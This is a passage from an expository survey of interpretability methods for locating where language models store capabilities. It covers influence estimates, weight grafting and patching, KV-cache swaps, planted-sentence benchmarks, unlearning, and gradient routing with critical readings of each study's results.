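Suppose a model has only one weight, and raising it slightly lowers the loss on z at a rate of 1 and raises f at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 2, the influence is −3 × ½ × (−1) = 1.5, so counting z more heavily in training would raise f. If the curvature is 20, the influence is only 0.15, because moving the weight raises the loss on the rest of the data faster. For a language model, H is far too large to compute, so researchers use approximations.

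*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) restricts every term in this formula to the weights of one attention head and uses f to measure how well that head performs its function. For an induction head, f is how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct token to copy in random sequences that contain repetitions. The researchers have to choose the head beforehand, because the method finds the examples that shaped a component but doesn't locate the component itself.

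The researchers tested the method on the four smallest Pythia models. In the smallest, which has 14 million parameters, the induction head forms between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Public checkpoints are often 1,000 steps apart, which is too far to follow the head's formation, so they retrained the models and saved them more often. They scored every example from the period when the head formed and selected roughly the top tenth. Then they trained the models again, either ignoring the gradients from those examples or adding extra copies of them.

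Removing the selected examples delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. Many of the selected examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless characters, which makes sense because an induction head predicts repetitions.

Chen, Luo and Pan next had a language model describe the patterns in the top examples from the smallest model and write programs to generate artificial text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score of all four models:

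| Model | Examples scored | Induction score, ordinary training | Induction score, artificial text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,024,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-31M | 1,228,800 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia-70M | 1,024,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 819,200 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The method finds more than simple repetition. In a separate comparison, the examples that the influence scores selected helped the head more than extra text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens.

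Chen, Luo and Pan overstate their result when they call the selected examples both necessary and sufficient for the head. Models trained with extra copies of these examples eventually reached scores similar to those of models trained without them. The head kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples in the period. The selected examples affected how quickly the head formed, but the model could learn the same function from the rest of the data.

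The examples selected for one induction head also had large influence scores for other induction heads, and removing or duplicating them changed those heads too. The estimate therefore links data to a function more reliably than to a particular component.

Restricting the formula to one head also leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so an example that improves the earlier head can help the induction head without changing the induction head's own weights. Chen, Luo and Pan considered adding up influence along the whole route, but expected the result to be noisy and to mix the two heads' contributions.

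### Locating a capability in the corpus

Influence estimates can also link training documents directly to a model's test performance, without involving a component. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a training corpus that support social reasoning in OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used gradients to estimate the influence of 5.68 million documents on four multiple-choice tests. Scores for individual documents were too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats and averaged the scores within each of the 576 combinations.

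Across the 576 groups, scores for SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, had correlations of at most 0.22 with scores for the other three tests, which covered science reasoning, science and mathematics knowledge, and social-science knowledge. The scores for those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Documents about literature in a customer-support format had the strongest positive influence on SocialIQA but a negative influence on the other tests.

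To check these estimates, Matlin and colleagues trained the model to forget influential groups of documents and, for comparison, random groups from the same topics. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost from forgetting the influential groups than from forgetting the random ones.

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
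| Science and mathematics knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The estimates were clearly predictive for only one of the four tests, and for science reasoning the random groups mattered more. Matlin and colleagues later found that targeted forgetting also caused selective damage in two models trained on other corpora, but the map of influential documents was specific to each corpus.

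This evidence traces social reasoning to documents in the training data, but not to particular layers or heads. Forgetting a group of documents can change weights anywhere in the model, so the lower SocialIQA performance supports only the map of the corpus.

### Functions that move between components

Records of training are hardest to interpret when a function moves from one component to another. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through pretraining in language models of several sizes. Abilities and the types of component that support them appeared after similar amounts of training text in small and large models. The overall algorithm then stayed the same, but the attention heads that carried it out could change, and the size of the circuit could fluctuate considerably.

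Suppose that head A learns to copy names by step 10,000 and head B has replaced it in that role by step 100,000. A researcher could correctly trace the original improvement to A with a gradient log, and correctly identify B by ablating the finished network. Rewinding B to step 10,000 would probably harm the skill, but a researcher with only that result might conclude that the model first learned to copy names after that step. To see B replace A, the researcher would need the checkpoints in between.

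Chen, Luo and Pan saw something similar when they changed the training data. Induction heads kept their roles in Pythia-14M, but in Pythia-160M some heads weakened while others strengthened, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. Someone who followed only that head could have concluded that the model had lost the function, when other heads had taken it over.

### Whether change predicts importance

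Despite these difficulties, the size of a change can sometimes be a good guide to a unit's importance. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. For each of the 20 units in its first hidden layer, they compared the distribution of incoming weights before and after training, then zeroed the unit. The more the distribution had changed, the more accuracy tended to fall. The same trend appeared across 400 units in 20 further networks. In the original network, four units had hardly changed and zeroing them had little effect, while zeroing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points.

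This network started from random weights and learned only one task, so nearly everything training changed contributed to the score the researchers measured, and no weight had the role of d. Comparing distributions is also a crude measure of change, since a unit whose weights swapped values would appear unchanged.

In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) tested a different prediction on a much larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. If large gradients mark the parts that post-training will change, the blocks of the base model with the largest gradients should differ most from their counterparts in the assistant. A block is one layer's attention heads and MLP, and Gemma-2-2B has 26. The correlation between a block's gradient, relative to the size of its weights, and the block's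 change in direction was −0.12, which is practically none.

Depth was a better predictor, with later blocks changing direction more. But the ranking of blocks by change depends on the measure. When Wang measured how far the weights had moved relative to their size, the middle blocks had changed most and the late ones least.

The two findings do not conflict. Meyes and colleagues compared change with the effect of ablation, while Wang compared gradients with change and did not ablate anything. Wang also measured the gradients on only 12 general English texts, at one point, before post-training began. The examples Google used for post-training may have produced large gradients in different blocks, and small gradients in a consistent direction can move a weight further than large ones that cancel. To check either possibility, Wang would have needed the post-training data or the checkpoints saved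 during post-training, and neither is public.

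## Transplanting weights between a model before and after training

Few developers publish a full record of a training run, but many publish a pretrained model and a fine-tuned version of it. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the weight difference, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed. Weight transplants test which of those changes a capability depends on.

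### The size and position of the changes

The search would be easier if fine-tuning changed only a few weights, and results from 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning does this. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns to favour the ones that earn a high reward. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning or related methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. These methods left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, usually left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

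Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, so the changes were not concentrated in any one part of the network. Training only those weights seemed to be enough. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and let only those weights change, the new models did slightly better than the originals. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one new model scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for its original. To show that these weights are special, a researcher would also have to train random sets of weights of the same size.

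Much of the apparent lack of change comes from rounding. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain that bfloat16, a common number format for weights, registers a change only if it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight's size. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction to move the roughly 0.00008 that changes its rounded value. Training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps add up. In five models, about 99% of the weights received a gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights were the same afterwards. A list of changed weights is therefore biased toward small weights, which need a smaller change to cross the threshold.

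Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test for changed weights that allows for this rounding. They found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and that most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also compared five models trained from the same starting weights on different data, such as mathematics or code, and with different algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In one middle layer, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

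Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model largely determines where changes appear, whatever the training data. The figures support a moderate version of this claim. But if training on mathematics and training on code tend to change the same weights, the positions of the changes reveal less about either skill than about the starting model. The changes made to those weights may still differ. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning and found that, within each layer, they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

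### Learning which weights to transplant

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call a weight transplant "grafting" and write it as

grafted weights = pretrained weights + mask × weight difference

The mask is 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and 0 for the others. To find a small mask, Panigrahi and colleagues started with the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, then used gradient descent to add and drop weights so that the grafted model did better on the task. They chose only between each weight's two existing values and did not train the weights further.

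They applied the method to 13 text-classification tasks in RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. Masks of fewer than 8,500 weights, at most 0.01% of the model, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task with a large training set. These are four of the results:

| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy | Grafted accuracy | Same prediction from both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.3% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
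| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 92.7% | 91.1% | 95.1% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 81.8% | 78.0% | 86.4% |

Some of that accuracy would come from guessing, which gives about 50% on QNLI because it has two possible answers. The graft recovered 34.7 of the 38 points above that level, or 91%, which is still a large share for so few weights.

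Masks made up only of the weights that had changed most did much worse at this size than the learned masks, although the two shared many weights. The size of a weight's change is therefore useful for narrowing the search for the weights behind a capability, but isn't enough to identify them.

The results above come from models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent, and a small mask does not always exist for other models. Panigrahi and colleagues found no comparably small graft that worked well in models fine-tuned with AdamW, a variant of Adam that is standard for language models. They found small grafts again when they penalised the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning. The size of the graft a skill needs can therefore depend on the optimiser, even if the resulting models perform about equally well.

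Their experiments also show that normal fine-tuning may not put a skill in a part of the model that could learn it. Earlier work had shown that a model can learn a task when only its biases, the constants it adds to its sums, are fine-tuned. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted only the biases from a normally fine-tuned model, they recovered little of the skill.

A weakness of learned masks is that a search with millions of weights to choose from could assemble a combination that solves the task differently from the fine-tuned model. The high agreement between the two models' predictions makes this less likely, especially for film reviews, but does not rule it out.

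### Swapping weights by token position

A mask produces one hybrid model that processes every token with the same weights. In dynamic weight grafting, Nief and colleagues instead switch weights between tokens. They might use the fine-tuned weights for an actor's name and the pretrained weights for the words after it. Attention at later tokens uses intermediate results computed at earlier ones, so information from the fine-tuned weights can reach positions that use the pretrained weights.

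They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on invented facts about 1,000 films, then gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The table summarises the main results.

| Positions that used fine-tuned weights | Recall of the new facts |
|---|---|
| The first actor's name and the last token | Close to the fine-tuned model |
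| Every position except those | Close to zero |
| The last token only | Partial, and stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Every position except the last token | Close to zero in three models, much better in GPT-2 XL |

Fine-tuned weights can therefore help recall in two places. At the actor's name, they can add information about the film role to the residual stream, and later layers and tokens pass that information on. They can also retrieve the fact at the last token, even if the pretrained weights processed the name. For some models and wordings, one of these alone was enough for good recall.

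Nief and colleagues at one point describe the two routes as necessary and sufficient, which is accurate for the pair. Leaving out both routes shows only that the model needs at least one of them, just as zeroing a and b together did in the four-weight network. To test whether one route is necessary, that route has to be left out alone. The last row of the table shows the results of this test for the last token. Three models needed the fine-tuned weights there, while GPT-2 XL could often do without them.

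Every layer processes every token, so a token position doesn't identify a part of the network. Nief and colleagues therefore transplanted individual matrices at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, transplanting both the MLPs and the attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers restored most of the recall. Earlier knockout experiments by other researchers had found attention more important than MLPs for recalling facts. These findings are compatible, because knocking out attention also removes the information that the MLPs use, whereas a transplant leaves it in place.

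### Weight patching compared with activation patching

Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two approaches, ranking the same components both ways with the same models, prompts and score. They transplanted the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron at a time, a method they call weight patching.

One neuron rarely decides whether a whole answer obeys an instruction, so the researchers needed a more sensitive score than accuracy. They built it from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included an instruction, such as to write in capitals. They ran the fine-tuned model on both prompts and recorded its residual stream at a chosen layer and token. The anchor vector is

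v = average of (state with the instruction − state without it)

To choose the layer, they added each layer's v to the pretrained model's residual stream and kept the layer where this made the model follow the instruction most often. The best layers were in the middle or later part of the network. The anchor score F(M, x) is then the similarity between v and model M's state on prompt x. For a component c, the effect of weight patching is

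E(c) = average of [F(pretrained model with c's fine-tuned weights, x) − F(pretrained model, x)] / [F(fine-tuned model, x) − F(pretrained model, x)]

Suppose the pretrained model scores 0.2, the fine-tuned model scores 0.7, and transplanting one neuron raises the pretrained model's score to 0.3. The transplant closes 0.1 of the 0.5 gap, so the neuron's effect is 20%.

For activation patching, Sun and colleagues kept the pretrained weights and replaced the component's output with its output from the fine-tuned model on the same prompt. They scored the result with the same fraction. A head that only passes on a new signal can score highly on this test. In weight patching, the head receives its input from the pretrained model, so it scores highly only if its changed weights help produce the signal.

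The main experiments used pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. The six tasks were to avoid commas, add a title, write several sections, put the answer in quotation marks, highlight a given number of sections and write in English capitals.

On the capitals task, activation patching mostly selected attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching selected more neurons in early layers. Sun and colleagues then tested both selections:

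- Ablating a few of the heads from activation patching sharply reduced the fine-tuned model's performance, but transplanting their weights into the pretrained model recovered little of it.
- Ablating the early neurons from weight patching reduced performance even more, and transplanting their weights recovered much more.

The researchers conclude that the early neurons are candidate source components and the middle-layer heads are routing components. Attention patterns support this, as the heads attended much more to the words of the instruction than they did in the pretrained model.

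The recovery test favours weight patching because it measures much the same thing that weight patching used to choose the components, which is whether transplanting their weights helps. The ablation result is better independent evidence that the early neurons matter. Removing a relatively small group of them made performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the effect.

If the heads collect what the neurons supply, tracing backwards from the heads should lead to the neurons. For each of the 20 heads that ranked highest under activation patching, Sun and colleagues calculated which change to the head's input would most raise the anchor score. They then looked for earlier neurons whose weight differences pushed the input in that direction. In the 3B model, the overlap between these neurons and those found by weight patching averaged 0.35 across the 20 heads and six tasks. It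 ranged from 0.25 for avoiding commas to 0.51 for capitals, and the averages for the two larger models were similar.

This partly supports the proposed hierarchy. The lists overlap far more than expected by chance among so many neurons, but most of the neurons that tracing finds from a typical head are not on the weight-patching list. The two methods also share inputs. The tracing score multiplies weight differences by gradients of a quantity derived from the same anchor, so some agreement would be likely even if the account of sources and routers were wrong.

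### How good the shortcut is

Transplanting every neuron separately is very slow, so Sun and colleagues also used the first-order approximation:

estimated effect of c = average of [sum over c's weights of (weight difference × gradient of F)] / [F(fine-tuned model, x) − F(pretrained model, x)]

They calculate the gradient in the pretrained model. The next table shows how many of the top 20 heads and top 1,000 neurons the approximation and exact weight patching had in common, and how long each method took to score the neurons.

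| Model | Shared heads | Shared neurons | Exact method | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The shortcut is good enough to produce a list of candidates for exact testing. But in the two larger models, about half of its top neurons are not among the top neurons found by exact testing, so claims about particular neurons need the slower exact test. The errors may arise partly because fine-tuning can change a neuron's detecting and writing weights together, which causes the same problem for gradients as the product f = ab.

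### How much "source" depends on the comparison

The anchor limits which components weight patching can find. A component that acts after the anchor layer cannot change the state there, so its anchor score is zero however much its fine-tuned weights contribute to the capability. Sun and colleagues assessed later components separately, by how far they moved the model's next-token predictions towards those of the fine-tuned model. Some later neurons were also important under ablation, and transplanting them recovered much of the behaviour. The anchor scores therefore do not establish that fine-tuning wrote the capability only into early neurons. The contrast with activation patching is a safer conclusion, because both methods used the same anchor and only one favoured the middle-layer heads.

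For each head, the researchers transplanted only the query weights, which help determine where the head attends, and the output weights. They left out the key and value weights because several heads share them in many current models. If fine-tuning had changed a head mainly through those weights, the test would miss the change. The researchers transplanted all of a neuron's weights, so part of the apparent difference between neurons and heads might come from leaving out some of the heads' weights.

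The anchor also limited the choice of tasks. Most IFEval instructions did not yield a direction strong enough for a reliable test, so the results apply to instructions whose effect one vector can largely reproduce. A skill that requires several steps of calculation might have no such vector.

The scores also depend on which two models are compared. For example, if the starting model had already learned to recognise requests for capitals, the neurons responsible might have almost the same weights in both models and so score close to zero.

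### What the prompt carries

Fine-tuned weights may be needed only while the model processes the prompt, or also while it generates the answer. A transformer's attention layers store a key vector and a value vector for each token in the KV cache, and the model uses this stored information when it processes later tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had a fine-tuned model process the prompt and a pretrained one generate the answer from the fine-tuned model's cache, then reversed the roles. By "pretrained" they mean the model before their own fine-tuning, which could already follow instructions.

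The experiments covered 12 behaviours in Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Behaviour | Fine-tuned model reads, original model writes | Original model reads, fine-tuned model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as always answering in German or in lowercase | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Dispositions, such as giving harmful advice or agreeing with users' claims about geography | Often appears | Mostly disappears |
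| Capabilities, such as extracting records or converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation | Mostly absent | Mostly remains |

There were exceptions. In Qwen2.5, the lowercase habit appeared in only about 48% of answers after the patch. Conversion to pronunciation transferred partly, and step-by-step reasoning in Llama survived the swap in both directions. For the dispositions, transfer often depended on including the last token of the prompt. Agreement with users transferred most strongly when the fine-tuned model also processed each token of the answer.

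The patch had its largest effects at a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as those in the system prompt and the markers around the user's message. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning adds a kind of steering signal at these positions that activates behaviour the original model could already produce. This fits the conventions well, since any of these models can write German.

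The results for facts are similar to those for capabilities. Nief and colleagues used fine-tuned weights for every token except the last, which in effect gave the pretrained model a fine-tuned cache. Three of their four models then recalled almost nothing. Recalling a new fact seems to require, more often than following a new convention does, that the model have the fine-tuned weights when it answers.

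This split between cache and weights depends on the training method. The models relied less on the cache for conventions when Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. Either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights could then be enough on its own. Such a swap shows when the fine-tuned weights matter but does not identify which of them matter.

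### When fine-tuning turns on older machinery

If the pretrained model already had most of a capability, the weight difference may contain only the changes that activated it. In the four-weight network, r passed a signal along, but it could also represent a complex mechanism built during pretraining, with a and b as two switches. The transplants would give the same results, which would correctly identify what fine-tuning added but show almost nothing about how the network does the task.

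*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found a case of this in entity tracking, which requires a model to follow the properties of things as a text describes them. The pretrained model's circuit for the task remained in three fine-tuned models and worked the same way. Fine-tuning had added components to the circuit, but these performed the same functions. The researchers showed this by patching activations between models, and they caution that one task is too little evidence to call the pattern typical.

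Fine-tuning can also hide an ability without removing it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes fine-tuning that added a "wrapper", a small change on top of the pretrained machinery. In a model compiled from a known program, the wrapper occupied only a few weights, and pruning them restored the original ability. A researcher who examined only the weight difference would find the wrapper and could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had erased the ability there.

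The same concern applies to instruction following. Sun and colleagues selected tasks for which adding the anchor vector to the pretrained model made it comply, without any fine-tuned weights. The pretrained model must therefore have already had much of what it needed to write in capitals. The early neurons are better understood as signaling the model to use capitals than as giving it the ability to write them.

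A researcher can look for reused parts directly by giving them new inputs while keeping their old weights. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, developed a score of this kind. They fine-tuned models on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. Fine-tuning supplies the link from John Doe to Tokyo, but the link from Tokyo to Japanese comes from pretraining. For each component, two of their scores are

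informative score = (score with the component's fine-tuned weights) − (original score)

downstream score = (score with the component's output recomputed from its fine-tuned input and old weights) − (original score)

The informative score measures the effect of transplanting weights, which shows where fine-tuning stored the new fact. The downstream score identifies pretrained components that become useful once the new fact reaches them. A component that turns "Tokyo" into "Japanese" can have a high downstream score even if fine-tuning didn't change its weights. Feng and colleagues estimated both scores with gradients to save computation.

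They found that OLMo 7B stored new facts in both early and late layers. Fine-tuning only the early layers let the model answer questions that started from the new fact, such as the one about John Doe's language, because later layers could then use the fact. Fine-tuning only the late layers helped when the new fact came second. For example, a model that had learned the name of Tokyo's mayor could name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple, because the late layers could look up the mayor after earlier layers had identified the city.

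Feng and colleagues also tested where the reused machinery came from by continuing the models' pretraining on new facts and their implications. The models failed to generalise if they were trained on all the implications before the facts. When the facts came first, the models learned machinery for drawing such implications, and the researchers could transfer it to other versions of the model by adding and subtracting weights. The weight difference between an earlier pair of checkpoints can therefore capture older machinery that the difference between a later pair leaves out.

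### Interactions and pairs that differ in many ways

Transplanting one component at a time misses weights that work only together, as in f = ab, while undoing one change at a time misses redundant weights, as in the capped sum. Testing in both directions can detect both kinds of interaction, as with activation patching. Loos and Eberle patched the cache in both directions, which showed them that step-by-step reasoning in Llama had two sufficient routes.

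For larger groups, a learned mask chooses many weights jointly instead of testing every combination. It finds one sufficient set, but there may be others. Mixing two sets of weights can also create problems that neither model has. Nief and colleagues found that some hybrids gave most of their probability to common tokens such as "the", perhaps because parts of the model promoted different answers. A transplant that fails this way does not show that the weights lacked the information.

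The models in most published pairs also differ in many skills, so scoring a transplant on one task can't show whether the change helps with capitals specifically or with every instruction. To check for this, Sun and colleagues transplanted the top 2,000 early neurons for each task and tested the result on all six. The neurons usually helped most with their own task but also helped with some of the others, so part of their effect is shared across tasks.

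Transplanting weights can locate a capability more specifically when the two models are better matched. Nief and colleagues built such a pair using the "reversal curse", the tendency of language models that learn "A starred with B" to fail when asked who starred with B. They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on both orders. Both models learned the style of the text and the form of the task, but only the second learned the reversed facts. When the researchers transplanted weights from the second model into the first at the last token, transplanting only the MLPs and attention output matrices worked nearly as well as transplanting the MLPs and all the attention weights. The other attention weights had looked important when the starting model was an ordinary pretrained one, because that model also had to learn the form of the task.

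## Experiments in which the location is known in advance

Sun and colleagues found that activation patching and weight patching selected different components for writing in capitals. They could argue about which components were the sources but could not verify the answer, because nobody knew where fine-tuning had put the skill. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out in *LACUNA* (2026) that checking one method against another only measures how well the two agree. Some researchers therefore choose the location first, then train or build a network to match.

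The right location still depends on the question. Suppose a researcher had made the four-weight network by training only a and b. A record of that training would list a and b, so ablation, which picks r, would score zero. If a researcher had written the same network by hand, they would list r, a and b as the parts that compute y, and ablation would find one of the three.

### Writing a sentence into chosen neurons

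Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 new sentences in four language models. Each sentence defined something that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons. They then fine-tuned only the weights with which those neurons write to the residual stream, until the model could recite the sentence.

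Each localisation method had to name the same percentage of neurons in every layer. Its recall is the share of the chosen neurons that it found. Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

- *Zero-out* disables each neuron in turn and measures the rise in loss on the sentence.
- *Integrated gradients* uses zero as the substitute for each neuron's activation.
- *Activations* ranks neurons by the size of what they write, without any intervention.
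- *Slimming* trains a mask over all the neurons at once, to keep the sentence with as few neurons as possible.
- *Hard Concrete* does the same but pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

A companion test used passages that the models had memorised in pretraining, whose location nobody knew. Each method named 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. The researchers zeroed them and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on that passage and on the other memorised passages. These are the results for Pythia 2.8B:

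| Method | Recall, 1% of neurons trained | Recall, 0.1% trained | Loss on the target passage | Loss on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3% | 48.5% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 37.0% | 48.3% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 18.0% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-out | 10.6% | 16.5% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Activations | 7.8% | 21.6% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random neurons | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

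All five methods did much better than chance, but zero-out, which disables neurons one at a time, missed most of the planted ones. With five times as many guesses in the 0.1% condition, zero-out's recall rose only to 26.6%, while Hard Concrete's rose to 86.7%. The two mask methods led throughout, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because masks assess many neurons together. They also say that both tests rank the five methods in the same order, with activations last, but activations beat zero-out and integrated gradients in one column of the table.

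In the deletion test, the neurons that Hard Concrete chose for one mailing address often mattered for other addresses too, and the method also confused poems, Shakespeare and the Bible with one another. Either the method was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations without a known location.

The known location of a planted sentence is only the set of neurons that were trained to produce it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these neurons may contribute nothing, in which case a method would be right to leave them out. The benchmark also counts it as a mistake when a method selects a frozen neuron, even one that the model needs to recite the sentence, like r. The benchmark is also useless for comparing the two families of methods, because fine-tuning changed only the trained neurons, and subtracting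 the old weights from the new ones would identify all of them.

Boglioni and colleagues closed that loophole by letting all the weights change. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights in most of the network. Text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated the whole model.

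They used these models to test unlearning methods, which try to remove specified information from a trained model. To see whether a method had changed the right weights, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods had an AUROC of 0.515, and a method that had been given the location had an AUROC of 0.915. Yet the two methods suppressed the addresses almost equally well. After further fine-tuning, fewer addresses resurfaced with the method that had been given the location, but it had no such advantage for phone and licence numbers.

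This is strong evidence that a model can stop producing information without much change to the weights that training used to store it. It is weaker evidence against localisation methods. Boglioni and colleagues relied on earlier findings about which layers to edit instead of running causal tracing themselves. They also scattered the planted weights at random, so every layer and neuron holds a similar share of them. A method that selects whole layers or neurons would therefore score about 0.5 however good it was.

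### Directing what training writes where

Researchers can also reserve part of a network for a capability while the network learns everything else. Maini and colleagues did this for wrong labels with *example-tied dropout*. In each layer of an image classifier, some neurons are always active. Each training example also has a few neurons of its own, which are active only when that example is in the batch. Features that help with many images should end up in the shared neurons, leaving the others to memorise individual examples. After training, the researchers disabled all the example-specific neurons:

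| Dataset, with 10% wrong labels | Accuracy on mislabelled examples | Accuracy on correctly labelled examples | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

Most of the correctly labelled examples that the network lost were unusual or ambiguous, or had wrong labels in the original dataset, so the network had probably memorised them too. With more shared neurons, the network kept more of the clean examples but also more of the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues' result shows that training can confine memorisation, but not that it normally does. In the same classifiers without this kind of training, they had found the neurons behind wrong labels scattered across layers.

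*Gradient routing*, from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leaves the network's predictions alone and changes only how it learns from them. Ordinary backpropagation calculates the gradient for a part v of the network from the gradients of the parts u that it feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α that the researcher sets for each connection and training example:

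routed gradient at v = Σᵤ α × (routed gradient at u) × (∂u/∂v)

An α of 1 leaves the term unchanged, and an α of 0 stops the example from teaching v through that connection.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this *absorption*. They argue that the routed examples create a useful feature in the reserved region, and that this feature then helps predict related text, so learning it again elsewhere would improve predictions less.

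They also tried to confine virology to a small part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. Zeroing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from a dataset of hazardous knowledge and by 1.94 on general web text, so the initial damage was not specific to virology. After brief fine-tuning on general text and two of the biology examples, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the score barely changed the biology figure. The neurons held something specific to biology, but the model had also come to rely on them to predict general text.

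*Selective gradient masking*, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addresses that dependence by training the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Network that makes the prediction | Weights that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
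| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

Shilov and colleagues block the updates to the weights directly during training, then set the reserved weights to zero afterward. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at activations, which alters the gradients of earlier parts of the network and still lets some weights outside the region learn from the target text.

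In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Removing these left the model worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. Filtering out those articles leaves in the biology found in articles on other subjects, which the reserved weights could absorb. The model learned everything else more slowly, as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less compute.

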